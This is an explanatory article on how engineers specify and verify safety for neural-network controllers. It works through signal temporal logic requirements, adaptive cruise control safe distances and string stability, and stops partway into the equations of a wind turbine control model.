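# Safety assurance of neural-network controllers in adaptive cruise control, wind turbines and smart grids

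## What a neural-network controller is and how its safety requirements are written

A neural-network controller is a trained neural network that converts sensor readings into commands for a physical machine, many times a second. In a car with adaptive cruise control, the command is to accelerate or brake by a given amount. In a wind turbine, it may be the torque that the generator applies to the shaft, and in an electricity grid, the power that a battery supplies or absorbs. For decades, engineers have run such machines with classical controllers, which they design from equations. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence others can check, that the machine will stay within its limits when a neural network replaces the classical controller. It draws on control engineering and on formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with exact specifications and proofs that a system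 meets them.

### The closed loop

*Control System Design* (Antsaklis and Gao, 2005) opens with ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed regardless of traffic and has all the parts of a feedback control system. Suppose a driver sets the speed to 60 miles per hour. The car is the plant, which means the physical machine being controlled or the equations that represent it. A sensor measures the car's actual speed. The controller subtracts that speed from 60 to get the error, then uses the error to compute a new position for the gas pedal. A device called the actuator moves the pedal. The car speeds up or slows down, the sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call the controller and plant together the closed loop, because each acts on the other over time.

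This matters for safety because nobody can judge a controller by looking at its commands one at a time. A slightly wrong command changes the speed from which the controller computes the next one, and the errors may then cancel or pile up. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the point as one equation. Let x be the state of the plant, meaning the numbers that describe it at a given moment, and let f be the rule by which the plant moves from one state to the next under a command u. If the controller π chooses the command from the state, then

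x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))),

and the whole future follows from the starting state (plus whatever the outside world does, such as a hill or another car braking). Safety requirements concern that sequence of states.

### PID and model predictive control

The most common classical controller is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. Antsaklis and Gao put its share of industrial applications at over 95 percent. It adds three terms: u = K_P·e + K_I·∫e dt + K_D·de/dt, where e is the error. On a long hill, the first term opens the throttle in proportion to the missing speed. By itself, that usually leaves the car a little under 60, since a fixed shortfall produces only a fixed amount of extra throttle. The second term sums past errors, so it keeps growing while the shortfall lasts and closes the remaining gap. The third responds to how fast the error is changing and eases the throttle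 as the speed recovers. Engineers choose the three constants, often by trial and error. The formula has no term for a limit, so a PID controller keeps a distance only as well as engineers have tuned it.

Model predictive control (MPC) does include the limits in its calculation. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Starting from the current state, the controller uses a model of the controlled system to predict the effects of different command sequences over a fixed horizon, such as the next few seconds. It solves for the sequence with the lowest total cost among those that satisfy the constraints, applies only the first command, then measures the new state and solves the problem again. For a car, the cost might combine deviation from the set speed with harshness of braking, while the distance to the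 car ahead enters as a constraint. The constraints are enforced on the predictions, so the real system can violate them if the model is inaccurate. Sometimes no sequence satisfies the constraints, for example after another car has cut in too close, and the solver cannot return a solution. Practical designs therefore often replace strict constraints with heavy penalties, so that the solver can still find the least bad plan.

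### Training a network to do the same job

A neural network of this kind is a long formula built from simple steps. De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, trained one that takes in eight numbers and outputs two. It has three layers of 512 units between the input and the output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a smooth curve. Training sets the network's roughly 530,000 adjustable numbers.

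One way to set the network's weights is imitation. Engineers take an existing controller, usually a slow MPC, as the expert. They compute the expert's commands in many states and adjust the network to match them closely, typically by minimising the squared difference. However, an MPC may give two very different commands in nearly the same state, such as swing left and swing right. A network that minimises squared error then learns their average, which may not work at all. A more general problem is covariate shift. The training states come from runs in which the expert controlled the plant. When the network takes over, its small errors carry the plant into states that the expert rarely visited, where there are few data and the errors grow. The standard remedy, dataset aggregation (DAgger), is to run the partly trained network, compute the expert's commands in the states it reached, add these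 to the data and train again.

De Baecke and colleagues ran 1,441 rounds of a more efficient version of this on a Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm that has to swing a hanging rod upright and balance it. They then compared the MPC with the network trained to imitate it, in simulation, from 1,000 random starting states. The MPC got the rod upright in time from 958 of them and the network from 957, but they failed from different states. In 43 cases only the MPC succeeded, in 42 only the network did, and in none did both fail. So an engineer who has spent years building confidence in an MPC and learning where it fails can't simply apply that knowledge to a network that imitates it.

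The other way is reinforcement learning, which needs no expert. The network issues commands, usually in a simulation, and a program computes a reward after each step. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to favour commands that led to more total reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) compares the vocabularies of the two fields. It writes the objective as the expected value of the sum of γᵗ·r(t), where r is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward is a control engineer's cost with the sign reversed. The main practical difference from MPC is that reinforcement learning optimises beforehand and only the finished network goes into the machine, whereas MPC optimises at every step while the machine is running.

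For adaptive cruise control, *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses a reward that penalises the network when the car comes closer than the safe distance and increases as the car's speed approaches the driver's setting. This reward is sensible, but it doesn't act as a limit, because its terms are added together and extra speed at other times may offset a short breach of the safe distance. The objective is also an average over many runs, so a disaster in one run out of a hundred thousand hardly changes it. Reiter and colleagues note that rare, large deviations are particularly hard for these algorithms to learn from.

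### Why engineers want a network, and what they give up

The most obvious reason is speed. On the pendulum, the slowest MPC calculation took 733 milliseconds and the slowest network evaluation took just under 1 millisecond on a graphics processor, which raises the control rate from about 1.4 to 1,000 commands per second. In *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025), the solver for a small balancing robot took several hundred milliseconds on a desktop processor, while the network took under 0.3 milliseconds on board. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), the tool needed a command every millisecond, and the exact MPC consistently missed that deadline. The worst-case running time matters more than the average here. A typical network performs the same arithmetic every time, so engineers can put a tight bound on its running time, but they often have no bound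 for a general nonlinear solver.

How much this speedup matters depends on the machine. In a voltage-tracking task, *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026) measured 5.3 microseconds for the network and 7.2 for the MPC, a saving of about a quarter. For the chemical reactor in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), the network took 0.59 milliseconds on average, compared with 20.73 for the MPC, but the reactor takes a new command only every half minute, so the MPC was already fast enough.

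The second reason is that some goals are hard to write in a form that a solver can handle. The best evidence comes from drone racing. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared a network trained by reinforcement learning with two methods based on optimal control, the family that includes MPC. When they gave the network the same objective as the MPC, to follow a precomputed path, it followed the path less accurately. The network outperformed both methods when they rewarded it for progress through the gates instead. It then finished every run in a realistic simulation, while one of the other methods finished 20 percent and the other finished none. On the physical drone, the network finished 85 percent of runs, compared with 50 percent and none for the other two. The advantage came from a better objective, not better optimisation. The results also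 show that a classical controller can fail badly when its model is wrong, so classical controllers should not be assumed to be safe.

Still, a learned controller loses some of the advantages of MPC. De Baecke and colleagues point out that plain imitation does not guarantee the constraints that the original MPC respected, and that an engineer who wants to change a setting has to regenerate the data and retrain. Reiter and colleagues find strong stability theory for MPC but little for reinforcement learning, and they warn that a learned controller's behaviour outside its training conditions is hardly predictable. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, attribute much of the difficulty to the fact that control theory developed around explicit equations, while a network's behaviour is implicit in its weights. An engineer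 can read a constraint in an MPC but not among 530,000 weights, so the constraint has to be written outside the network, in a form that a computer can check against the network's behaviour.

### Signal temporal logic

The usual form is signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give a clear account of it. A formula starts from a comparison between a measurable quantity and a threshold. For a car following another, a natural quantity is the margin: the actual distance minus the distance the car must keep (how large that is comes under adaptive cruise control). The comparison is then "margin ≥ 0". Three constructions do most of the work:

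- "Always", □[a,b] φ: the condition φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now.
- "Eventually", ◇[a,b] φ: φ holds at one moment or more in that window.
- "If, then within", □[a,b] (φ → ◇[0,c] ψ): whenever φ occurs in the window, ψ follows within c seconds.

STL also assigns each run a number called its robustness. A positive number means that the run satisfies the requirement, a negative number means that it violates it, and the size shows by how much. Zero is inconclusive. Robustness has several definitions. The one described here uses only minimum and maximum, and is the most common in testing and monitoring according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026). The robustness of "margin ≥ 0" at a given moment is the margin itself. "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two robustness values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes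 the minimum over its time window, because one bad moment is enough to violate it, and "eventually" takes the maximum, because one good moment is enough to satisfy it. "If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its robustness is the larger of the values for "not φ" and ψ.

Take a run of four measurements, one second apart, with margins of 4, 1.5, −0.5 and 2 metres.

| Second | Margin (m) | Score of "if negative, then non-negative within one second" |
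|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

The requirement "the margin is always non-negative" scores −0.5, the minimum of the middle column, so the run violates it by half a metre. The requirement "whenever the margin is negative, it is non-negative again within one second" uses the last column, where the score at each second is the larger of the current margin and the next one. At second 2, the margin is −0.5 but the next is 2, so the score is 2. At second 3 the record ends, so the score is just the current margin. Because the requirement must hold at every second, its overall score is the minimum of the column, 1.5, which is positive, so the run satisfies it.

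The same run therefore breaks one reasonable-sounding requirement and satisfies another. The score of 1.5 comes from second 1, before anything had gone wrong, so it would stay the same if the −0.5 were −40. The recovery requirement measures whether the car gets its distance back, not how much it lost, so it should be used only alongside the "always" requirement.

The same arithmetic works for any quantity a sensor can record. *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) applies it to the frequency of a power grid.

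### Five patterns of requirement

Song and colleagues built their 2022 benchmark from nine simulated machines, including the cruise-control car and a wind turbine, and sorted the requirements into five patterns. In these patterns, I and I′ stand for time windows.

| Pattern | Formula shape | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | □_I φ | φ holds throughout, without exception |
| Soft safety | □_I φ | φ should hold throughout; engineers measure the departures |
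| Steady state | ◇_I □_I′ φ | at some point φ sets in and holds for the whole of I′ |
| Resilience | □_I (φ → ◇_I′ ψ) | whenever the disturbance φ occurs, the recovery ψ follows within I′ |
| Liveness | ◇_I φ | at some point the machine does its job |

Hard and soft safety requirements are written in the same form, but violations are treated differently. A single breach of a hard requirement counts as a failure, while for soft requirements the benchmark records the average and largest deviation over 100 simulated runs. For several of the machines, the soft requirement is an error of exactly zero at all times. No one expects a controller to achieve this, so the requirement serves as a reference point for measuring deviation.

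The liveness requirement rules out a car that avoids collisions by never moving, which would also satisfy most of the other requirements. The paper's liveness formula for the car uses "eventually", meaning that the speed must be at least 1 at some moment in the 50-second run. A car already moving at that speed when the run begins therefore passes immediately and may stand still for the rest of the run. The benchmark's project website instead uses "always", which requires that speed throughout the run. A car that stops behind a stationary queue then fails, even though stopping was the right thing to do. In such a run, no controller can satisfy both liveness and hard safety for long.

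A driver wants something like "whenever the road ahead is clear, the car gets moving within a few seconds". This is an "if, then within" formula, which neither version quite captures. The discrepancy also affects how to interpret the benchmark's liveness results. All the controllers passed, and Song and colleagues conclude that none of them was safe merely because it was overly cautious. Under the paper's own "eventually" formula, the test is very easy to pass, so the result only weakly supports that conclusion.

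Slips like this are easy to make because someone has to translate each requirement from ordinary language into symbols. Researchers are trying to automate this translation with language models, as in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026). If the formula is wrong, a computer can check it perfectly and still be checking the wrong requirement.

### Three questions about a violation

People may ask three questions about a requirement once it is written as a formula, and they can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

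Falsification looks for violations by automatically searching for inputs that push the robustness below zero. A successful search produces a run that proves the violation, but a search that finds nothing does not rule one out. In the benchmark, falsification found hard-safety violations in several controllers that had shown none in 100 random simulations.

Showing that a violation is impossible in the model takes a proof that covers every permitted starting state and every permitted input. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown", which is common in this field, means that the program could not determine whether a violation is possible, so the controller may be perfectly safe or badly flawed. "Verified" applies to the network together with the equations that stand for the plant. If the real brakes are weaker than the equations assume,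 the proof does not cover the real car.

De Baecke and colleagues put a safety filter behind their network to stop violations in operation. The filter replaces each command with the nearest one that keeps the plant inside a set of states from which it can always continue to respect the limits. The machine may then stay within its limits even if the network has known faults, provided that the set is correct and the filter's model of the plant is accurate enough. Without a filter, the network's commands go straight to the brakes, even if the network has passed every test and has a safety proof.

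## Adaptive cruise control: the distance a car must keep

Adaptive cruise control holds the driver's set speed on an open road and slows to follow at a distance when a slower car is ahead. Researchers often test neural-network controllers on this task because the plant is simple, with two cars in one lane described by a handful of numbers. Deciding which distance counts as safe is the harder part.

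### The common research model

Many of these studies start from the simulated car in MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*, an example for its simulation software, Simulink. The controller receives the driver's set speed, the chosen time gap, the car's own speed, and radar measurements of the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. It outputs the acceleration the car should have. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu, 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which a second, lower-level controller turns that acceleration into throttle or brake signals. The neural networks in this research usually replace only the upper-level controller.

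The distance the car must keep grows with its own speed v:

d_safe = 10 + 1.4·v

The safe distance, d_safe, is 10 metres at standstill plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds, the time-gap setting. At the set speed of 30 metres per second (108 km/h), d_safe is 10 + 1.4 × 30 = 52 metres. The controller tracks the set speed when the gap is at least d_safe, and otherwise works to bring the gap back to d_safe.

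The car can speed up at no more than 2 m/s² and brake at no more than 3 m/s². It responds with a lag, and half a second after a new command it has made only about 63 percent of the change. The example starts with the car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind the lead car, which is 2 metres more than the rule requires. The lead car's acceleration then follows a sine wave.

### The requirements in signal temporal logic

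Song and colleagues wrote five requirements for this car, one for each of their patterns, and each applies to runs of 50 seconds. Below, d is the gap and v is the car's own speed.

| Pattern | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | □[0,50] (d ≥ d_safe) | the gap never falls below the required distance |
| Soft safety | □[0,50] (v ≤ v_set) | the car should not exceed the set speed |
| Steady state | ◇[0,50] □[0,40] (d ≥ d_safe + 0.2) | at some point, the car starts to hold the distance with 0.2 m to spare for 40 seconds |
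| Resilience | □[0,50] (d < d_safe + 0.2 → ◇[0,1] d ≥ d_safe + 0.2) | whenever the car loses that spare 0.2 m, it regains it within a second |
| Liveness | □[0,50] (v ≥ 1) | the car never moves slower than 1 m/s (the project website's version; the paper's formula asks for that speed only once) |

Because of the 0.2-metre threshold, a car that holds a margin of 0.1 metres for the whole run satisfies hard safety but fails both steady state and resilience. The steady-state formula allows its 40-second stretch to begin as late as second 50 and end at second 90. In a 50-second run, however, the stretch fits only if it begins in the first ten seconds, so a car that needs 15 seconds to settle has no full stretch left.

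*Benchmarks*, the website of a later project that trained its own networks for the same car, uses a variant with two requirements:

- □[0,50] (d ≥ 10 + 1.4·v and v ≤ 30)
- □[0,45] (d < 12 + 1.4·v → ◇[0,5] d ≥ 12 + 1.4·v)

The first is stricter than the original because it turns the set speed into a hard limit. The second requires a margin of 2 metres instead of 0.2 but allows the car five seconds to regain it instead of one. A car that keeps a constant margin of 1 metre passes the original resilience requirement but fails the variant. If the margin dips to 0.1 metres for three seconds and then returns to 3 metres, the car fails the original but can pass the variant. Results for "resilience" on the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

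The notation is also easy to misread, because d_safe stands for the constant 10 in *Benchmarks* but for the whole expression 10 + 1.4·v in the MathWorks model. Using the constant in the original hard safety formula would let the car follow at 10 metres at motorway speed.

### The time gap, the braking distance and the crash

These formulas require the car to keep a time-gap distance, which depends only on its own speed, and none of them refers to a crash. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) calls this the most common spacing strategy in adaptive cruise control, and explains the time gap as the time until a collision if the car in front stops suddenly and the follower keeps its speed. The time gap therefore allows time to react but doesn't account for how well the car can brake.

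The distance a car needs to avoid a crash depends on its brakes and on the closing speed, which is how fast the gap is shrinking. Suppose the car ahead holds a constant speed, the follower closes at c metres per second, and it brakes at a constant rate B. The closing speed reaches zero after c/B seconds and averages c/2 on the way, so the gap shrinks by

c²/(2B).

The crash itself is the moment the gap reaches zero. The table compares the two distances for a car at 30 m/s.

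| Speed of the car ahead (m/s) | Closing speed (m/s) | Time-gap distance (m) | Needed at 3 m/s² (m) | Needed at 5 m/s² (m) | Needed at 6 m/s² (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 52 | 16.7 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 52 | 66.7 | 40 | 33.3 |
| 0 | 30 | 52 | 150 | 90 | 75 |

A car that is closing on the one ahead at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² gets 10 metres closer before their speeds match, so 52 metres is plenty of room. If the car ahead is stationary, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 75 metres to stop, even braking at 6 m/s². If it starts braking 52 metres away, it hits the stationary car at 16.6 m/s, or about 60 km/h. At the research model's braking limit of 3 m/s², it would need 150 metres to stop.

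The time-gap rule can also be stricter than necessary. Two cars travelling 45 metres apart at 30 m/s are 7 metres closer than the rule allows, but they will not collide as long as both hold their speed. Papers that count hard-safety violations in the benchmark are therefore not counting collisions.

Ben Othmane and colleagues include braking in their safe distance, h·v + v²/(2a), where h is the headway time, v is the car's speed and a is a comfortable deceleration. With their typical values of 1.5 seconds and 3.4 m/s², a car at 30 m/s must stay 177 metres back. That is enough to stop behind a stationary car, but it is more than three times the research model's distance, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

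A car that meets the benchmark's hard safety requirement throughout a run can't crash during that run, because the gap never falls below 10 metres. But a car can meet the requirement at one moment and already be unable to avoid a crash.

### The losing set

A car in that position is in the losing set, the states from which no command can prevent a violation. If the violation is a crash and the car ahead holds its speed, the follower is in this set when the gap is smaller than the braking distance, c²/(2B). Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, base their proof for this task on the opposite condition, that the gap is at least c²/(2B).

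A digital controller also needs room for its own reaction interval. Once it has chosen an acceleration a, the car keeps to that choice for up to T seconds. Over that time the gap shrinks by cT + ½aT², and the closing speed changes to c + aT. The choice is safe only if the remaining gap still covers the braking distance from the new closing speed:

gap − cT − ½aT² > (c + aT)²/(2B)

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s² and an interval of 0.1 seconds, coasting requires a gap of 11 metres instead of 10, and accelerating at 2 m/s² requires 11.4. With an interval of half a second, coasting requires 15 metres and accelerating about 17. Teuber and colleagues add a second test for commands that brake hard enough to stop the closing before the interval ends. The gap is then smallest partway through the interval, so a check at the end could miss a collision.

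A controller can therefore fail seconds before it crosses any limit. Suppose a controller follows the research model's switching rule exactly, holding 30 m/s until the gap reaches d_safe, and a stationary car is in its lane. At 150 metres, the controller passes the last point at which full braking at 3 m/s² could prevent a crash. The margin is then 98 metres, so the hard safety requirement still holds with strongly positive robustness. The margin reaches zero 3.3 seconds later, and the controller brakes as hard as it can. The car crashes 1.9 seconds after that, at 24 m/s. A log of the run would show the first breach at 52 metres, although the controller needed to brake 98 metres earlier.

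Teuber and colleagues found a case like this in a network they had trained. The car crashed after the network made a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. Their constants are for demonstration (a braking rate of 100 is about ten times gravity if the units are metres and seconds), but the arithmetic is the same. The braking distance there is 25²/200, or about 3.1, so the network could still have avoided the crash. If the car coasts for one interval of 0.1 seconds, the gap falls to 2.5, which is shorter than the braking distance, and the crash is certain.

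The benchmark's hard safety requirement also has a losing set, which is larger because the car breaks the time-gap rule before it crashes. Braking at 3 m/s² lowers the required distance by 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 metres every second. If the car is closing faster than 4.2 m/s, the gap shrinks faster than the required distance, so the margin keeps falling even under full braking. By the time the closing speed drops to 4.2 m/s and the margin stops falling, the car has lost (c − 4.2)²/6 metres of margin, where c is the initial closing speed. At an initial closing speed of 10 m/s, the loss is 5.6 metres. A car with 5 metres of margin at that speed still meets the rule, but it will break it in about 1.3 seconds whatever the network does. The lag in the model's brakes makes this somewhat worse.

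### What the car ahead may do

These calculations assume that the car ahead holds its speed, as Teuber and colleagues do in their model. Real cars brake. Shang and Wang (2026), in *A Unified Dynamical Modeling Framework for Cruise Control and Adaptive Cruise Control*, use a safe distance in which both cars brake at the same rate β after the follower's reaction time t:

s_min + v·t + (v² − v_lead²)/(2β)

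Here s_min is the minimum spacing at standstill. The formula simplifies a rule called responsibility-sensitive safety. If both cars travel at the same speed, the last term is zero, leaving only the reaction distance and the standstill spacing.

A regulator may prefer a more cautious assumption than equal braking. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the parameters of United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Under these parameters, the automated car reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s², while the other car may brake at up to 7 m/s². The next table uses that reaction time for two cars both travelling at 30 m/s and leaves out any standstill spacing.

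| The car ahead | Gap needed if the follower brakes at 6 m/s² (m) | Gap needed if it brakes at 3 m/s² (m) |
|---|---|---|
| holds its speed | 0 | 0 |
| brakes as hard as the follower | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| brakes at 7 m/s² | 33.2 | 108.2 |
| stops dead | 97.5 | 172.5 |

The required gap ranges from zero to 172.5 metres, depending on which assumption is chosen. A gap of 52 metres is enough against a lead car braking at 7 m/s² if the follower can brake at 6 m/s². The research model's car can brake at only 3 m/s², so with this reaction time 52 metres is enough only if the lead car never brakes harder than about 3.7 m/s². A safety proof on this model means little unless the reader knows how hard the lead car could brake in it.

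Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger (2026), in *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability*, set fixed bounds on the lead car's speed and acceleration and a maximum on each follower's braking force. They subtract the effects of the worst slope and the worst disturbance from the braking that every car can be relied on to have. A car that brakes at 0.8 g on the level (g being the acceleration of gravity) has only about 0.7 g on a 10 percent downhill, so its stopping distance from 30 m/s increases from 57 to 65 metres. They do not count rolling friction towards braking, because in their model it vanishes as the car comes to rest.

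At the other extreme, *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis, 2026) assumes only that the lead car's speed is continuous and never negative. It proves that, with suitable gains, a follower that starts at or beyond its time-gap distance always stays at or beyond it. However, its model sets no limit on braking. With one choice of gains, the controller gives a follower exactly at the required distance an acceleration command of (v_lead − v)/h, where h is the time gap. If h is 1.4 seconds, the follower is travelling at 30 m/s and the lead car has just stopped, the command is to brake at 21 m/s², which is more than twice gravity and more than ordinary tyres can achieve.

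Trakas and colleagues point out the same weakness in one of their earlier designs. They had proved it safe on the assumption that the car could always apply the force the controller requested, so the guarantee might not hold during emergency braking, when people would most want it.

### Braking waves in a line of cars

If every car in a line of traffic brakes a little harder than the car in front, light braking by the first car can become a hard stop twenty cars back. Engineers call a line of cars "string stable" if such disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car.

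Shang and Wang work this out for a simple following law:

acceleration = k₁(gap − τ·v − η) + k₂(v_lead − v)

The first term corrects the distance, where τ is the time gap and η the standstill distance. The second term matches the speed of the car ahead. For this law, the line is string stable if and only if

k₂τ + ½k₁τ² ≥ 1.

They use constants that other researchers fitted to road measurements of commercial cars: k₁ = 0.053, k₂ = 0.293 and τ = 0.937 seconds. The left side is then 0.275 + 0.023, or about 0.30, far short of 1. To reach 1 with the same gains, τ would have to be about 2.7 seconds. In their simulation of a line of ten cars, the first car followed a speed profile recorded on the road, varying between about 21 and 24.5 m/s. By the end of the line, the range had grown to about 17 to 28 m/s. They also cite field experiments that found the same amplification in commercial systems.

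String stability and crash avoidance overlap, but a controller can have one without the other. Theodosis and colleagues show that one of their safety conditions, k₂τ ≥ 1, also guarantees string stability. However, with τ = 1, k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 0.1, the law is string stable but does not meet that condition. Trakas and colleagues point out that a line of cars may smooth out small changes in speed and still be unsafe under hard braking, because each car's braking force is limited, whatever the controller commands.

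They prove that their own controller has both properties when braking is limited. Each follower's speed stays within the range of speeds the car ahead has already reached, plus a fixed margin that is the same for every car and every length of line. Simulations with 2 to 100 followers were consistent with this. In the longer lines, the largest deviation from the leader's speed hardly changed with length, although the cars at the back responded later. The controller is classical and uses only on-board measurements of distance and speed.

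The benchmark's five requirements all describe a single follower, so none of them covers this property. A neural-network controller could meet all five and still send a larger braking wave to the car behind than it received. Eight controllers may already have amplified the braking that the tenth car in a line must respond to, so a proof that assumes the car ahead brakes gently may not apply there.

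Shang and Wang suggest a remedy that keeps the car-following law but changes when the car switches from following to holding its set speed. In simulation, switching at a smaller gap increased traffic flow by up to 58.6 percent and reduced speed variation by up to 39.7 percent. I would treat the traffic flow figure with caution because the increase comes from cars driving closer together.

By their formulas, cars travelling at a steady 23 m/s would settle about 15 metres apart, a time gap of roughly 0.7 seconds. This is below the minimum gap that the industry standard allows a driver to select.

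### The industry standard

That standard is ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), known to engineers as ISO 15622, from the International Organization for Standardization. It defines the time gap as the whole distance between the cars divided by the follower's speed. By that definition, the research model's 52 metres at 30 m/s is a time gap of 1.73 seconds, not 1.4. The main rules on distance are these:

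- The shortest time gap a driver can select is at least 0.8 seconds.
- Above 8 m/s, the system offers at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds.
- In steady following, the distance is at least the shortest time gap multiplied by the speed, and never less than a fixed minimum.
- When conditions are changing, the distance may temporarily fall below that minimum.

At 30 m/s, a 0.8-second gap is 24 metres, less than half the distance the research model requires. The last rule also allows behaviour that violates the benchmark's hard safety requirement, so a controller can comply with the standard and still fail the benchmark.

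The standard does not require the system to react to stationary or slow objects. An object counts as slow if it moves at less than 1 m/s or a tenth of the car's own speed, whichever is greater. Systems that work down to standstill try to stop behind a car they are already tracking, but their braking is limited. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) gives the standard's limits as 2 m/s² for acceleration, averaged over one second, and 3.5 m/s² for deceleration. At 3.5 m/s², a car needs 129 metres to stop from 30 m/s. ISO says the system is meant to support the driver and reduce workload, so the driver remains responsible for stationary cars that the time-gap rule doesn't cover.

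A fourth edition of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* is in draft and will replace the 2018 edition. Its scope keeps the exemption for stationary and slow objects. DIN, the German standards body, dates the draft to May 2026, with public comment ending on 4 August 2026 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2026).

### What runs in production cars

Shang and Wang call the adaptive cruise control systems in production cars proprietary black boxes, whose logic outsiders can only infer from driving data. That logic looks classical, because simple following laws like the one above reproduce the measured behaviour accurately. Ben Othmane and colleagues likewise describe PID as a common choice for the upper-level controller. MathWorks' *Hitachi Astemo Develops a Model Predictive Controller for Adaptive Cruise Control* describes one supplier's MPC for stop-and-go traffic. It is a vendor's success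 story, so its claim of halved development time deserves some scepticism, but it is reasonable evidence of the kind of controller the supplier built.

This evidence doesn't rule out a learned control law in some production car, because a network that imitates a simple following law well would produce much the same driving data.

Learned components are much more common in perception, where neural networks find vehicles and lane markings in camera images. A classical control law can then use the gap and relative speed that perception supplies. Some manufacturers also use learning to plan the car's path. Tesla has described recent versions of its supervised driving system as a single network that turns camera images into driving commands.

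The networks in the cruise-control benchmarks fit neither arrangement exactly. They replace the control law but receive the gap and relative speed as inputs, usually as exact values. If perception overestimates the gap by 5 metres, a car whose network has a valid safety proof can enter the losing set while the network's inputs still look safe. In an end-to-end system, the gap may not exist as a separate number inside the network, so engineers have to measure it independently before they can check any of the requirements above.

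## Wind turbines: limits on rotor speed, blade pitch, torque and load

A wind turbine's controller must respond to wind it cannot influence, much as an adaptive cruise controller must respond to the car ahead. A gust can push the rotor past its speed limit within seconds. Damage can also build up over decades, and it cannot be detected by checking any single moment of a run.

### Torque below rated wind, pitch above it

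The power a rotor takes from the wind is

P = ½·c_P·ρ·A·v³,

where ρ is the density of the air, A the area the blades sweep and v the wind speed. The power coefficient c_P is the share of the wind's power that the rotor captures. Because of the cube, a wind 10 percent faster carries 33 percent more power. Engineers build a turbine for a maximum output, its rated power, which it reaches at its rated wind speed. Below that speed the controller tries to capture as much power as possible, and above it the controller has to shed the excess.

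The controller does this with two commands, generator torque and blade pitch. Generator torque resists the rotation, so increasing it slows the rotor and reducing it lets the rotor speed up. Blade pitch is the angle of each blade about its own long axis, and turning the blades out of the wind reduces the power they capture.

*Hybrid Modelling of a Wind Turbine* (Schuler, Daher Adegas and Anta, 2017) describes how the standard controller divides its work between five regions. The three engineers worked at a GE research laboratory and wanted a benchmark for verification tools. Their turbine is a 5-megawatt design that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) made for concept studies, and they took its data from NREL's *Definition of a 5-MW Reference Wind Turbine for Offshore System Development*. The turbine's generator turns 97 times for each turn of the rotor, and the rated rotor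 speed is 12.1 revolutions per minute (rpm).

| Region | Generator speed (rpm) | Generator torque | Blade pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 670 | zero, so that the wind can start the rotor | 0° |
| 1.5 | 670 to 871 | rises in a straight line to meet region 2 | 0° |
| 2 | 871 to about 1,140 | proportional to the square of the speed | 0° |
| 2.5 | about 1,140 to 1,162 | rises steeply towards rated torque | 0° |
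| 3 | above 1,162 | rated power divided by speed | adjusted to hold 1,174 rpm |

The square law in region 2 works without measuring the wind. This rotor is most efficient when its blade tips move 7.55 times as fast as the wind. If the wind picks up, it drives the rotor harder than the generator resists, and the rotor speeds up until the two torques balance again at the same ratio of tip speed to wind speed.

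In region 3, a PI controller (a PID without the derivative term) sets the pitch from the error in generator speed. It has to react more gently in stronger wind, because one degree of pitch removes over four times as much power at 25 m/s as at the rated wind speed. A turbine that suits its site runs near region 2.5 much of the time, according to Schuler and colleagues, so the controller often switches between these control laws.

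Once the blades have pitched by 1° or more, NREL's controller uses the region 3 torque law at any speed. This keeps the power steady through a short lull in the wind but raises the torque as the rotor slows. NREL therefore caps the torque at 47,403 newton-metres (N·m), 10 percent above the rated 43,094.

### The GE model

The model has one equation for the rotor and one for the tower:

J·Ω′ = M_a − M_g/i

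m·x″ + c·x′ + k·(x − x₀) = F_a

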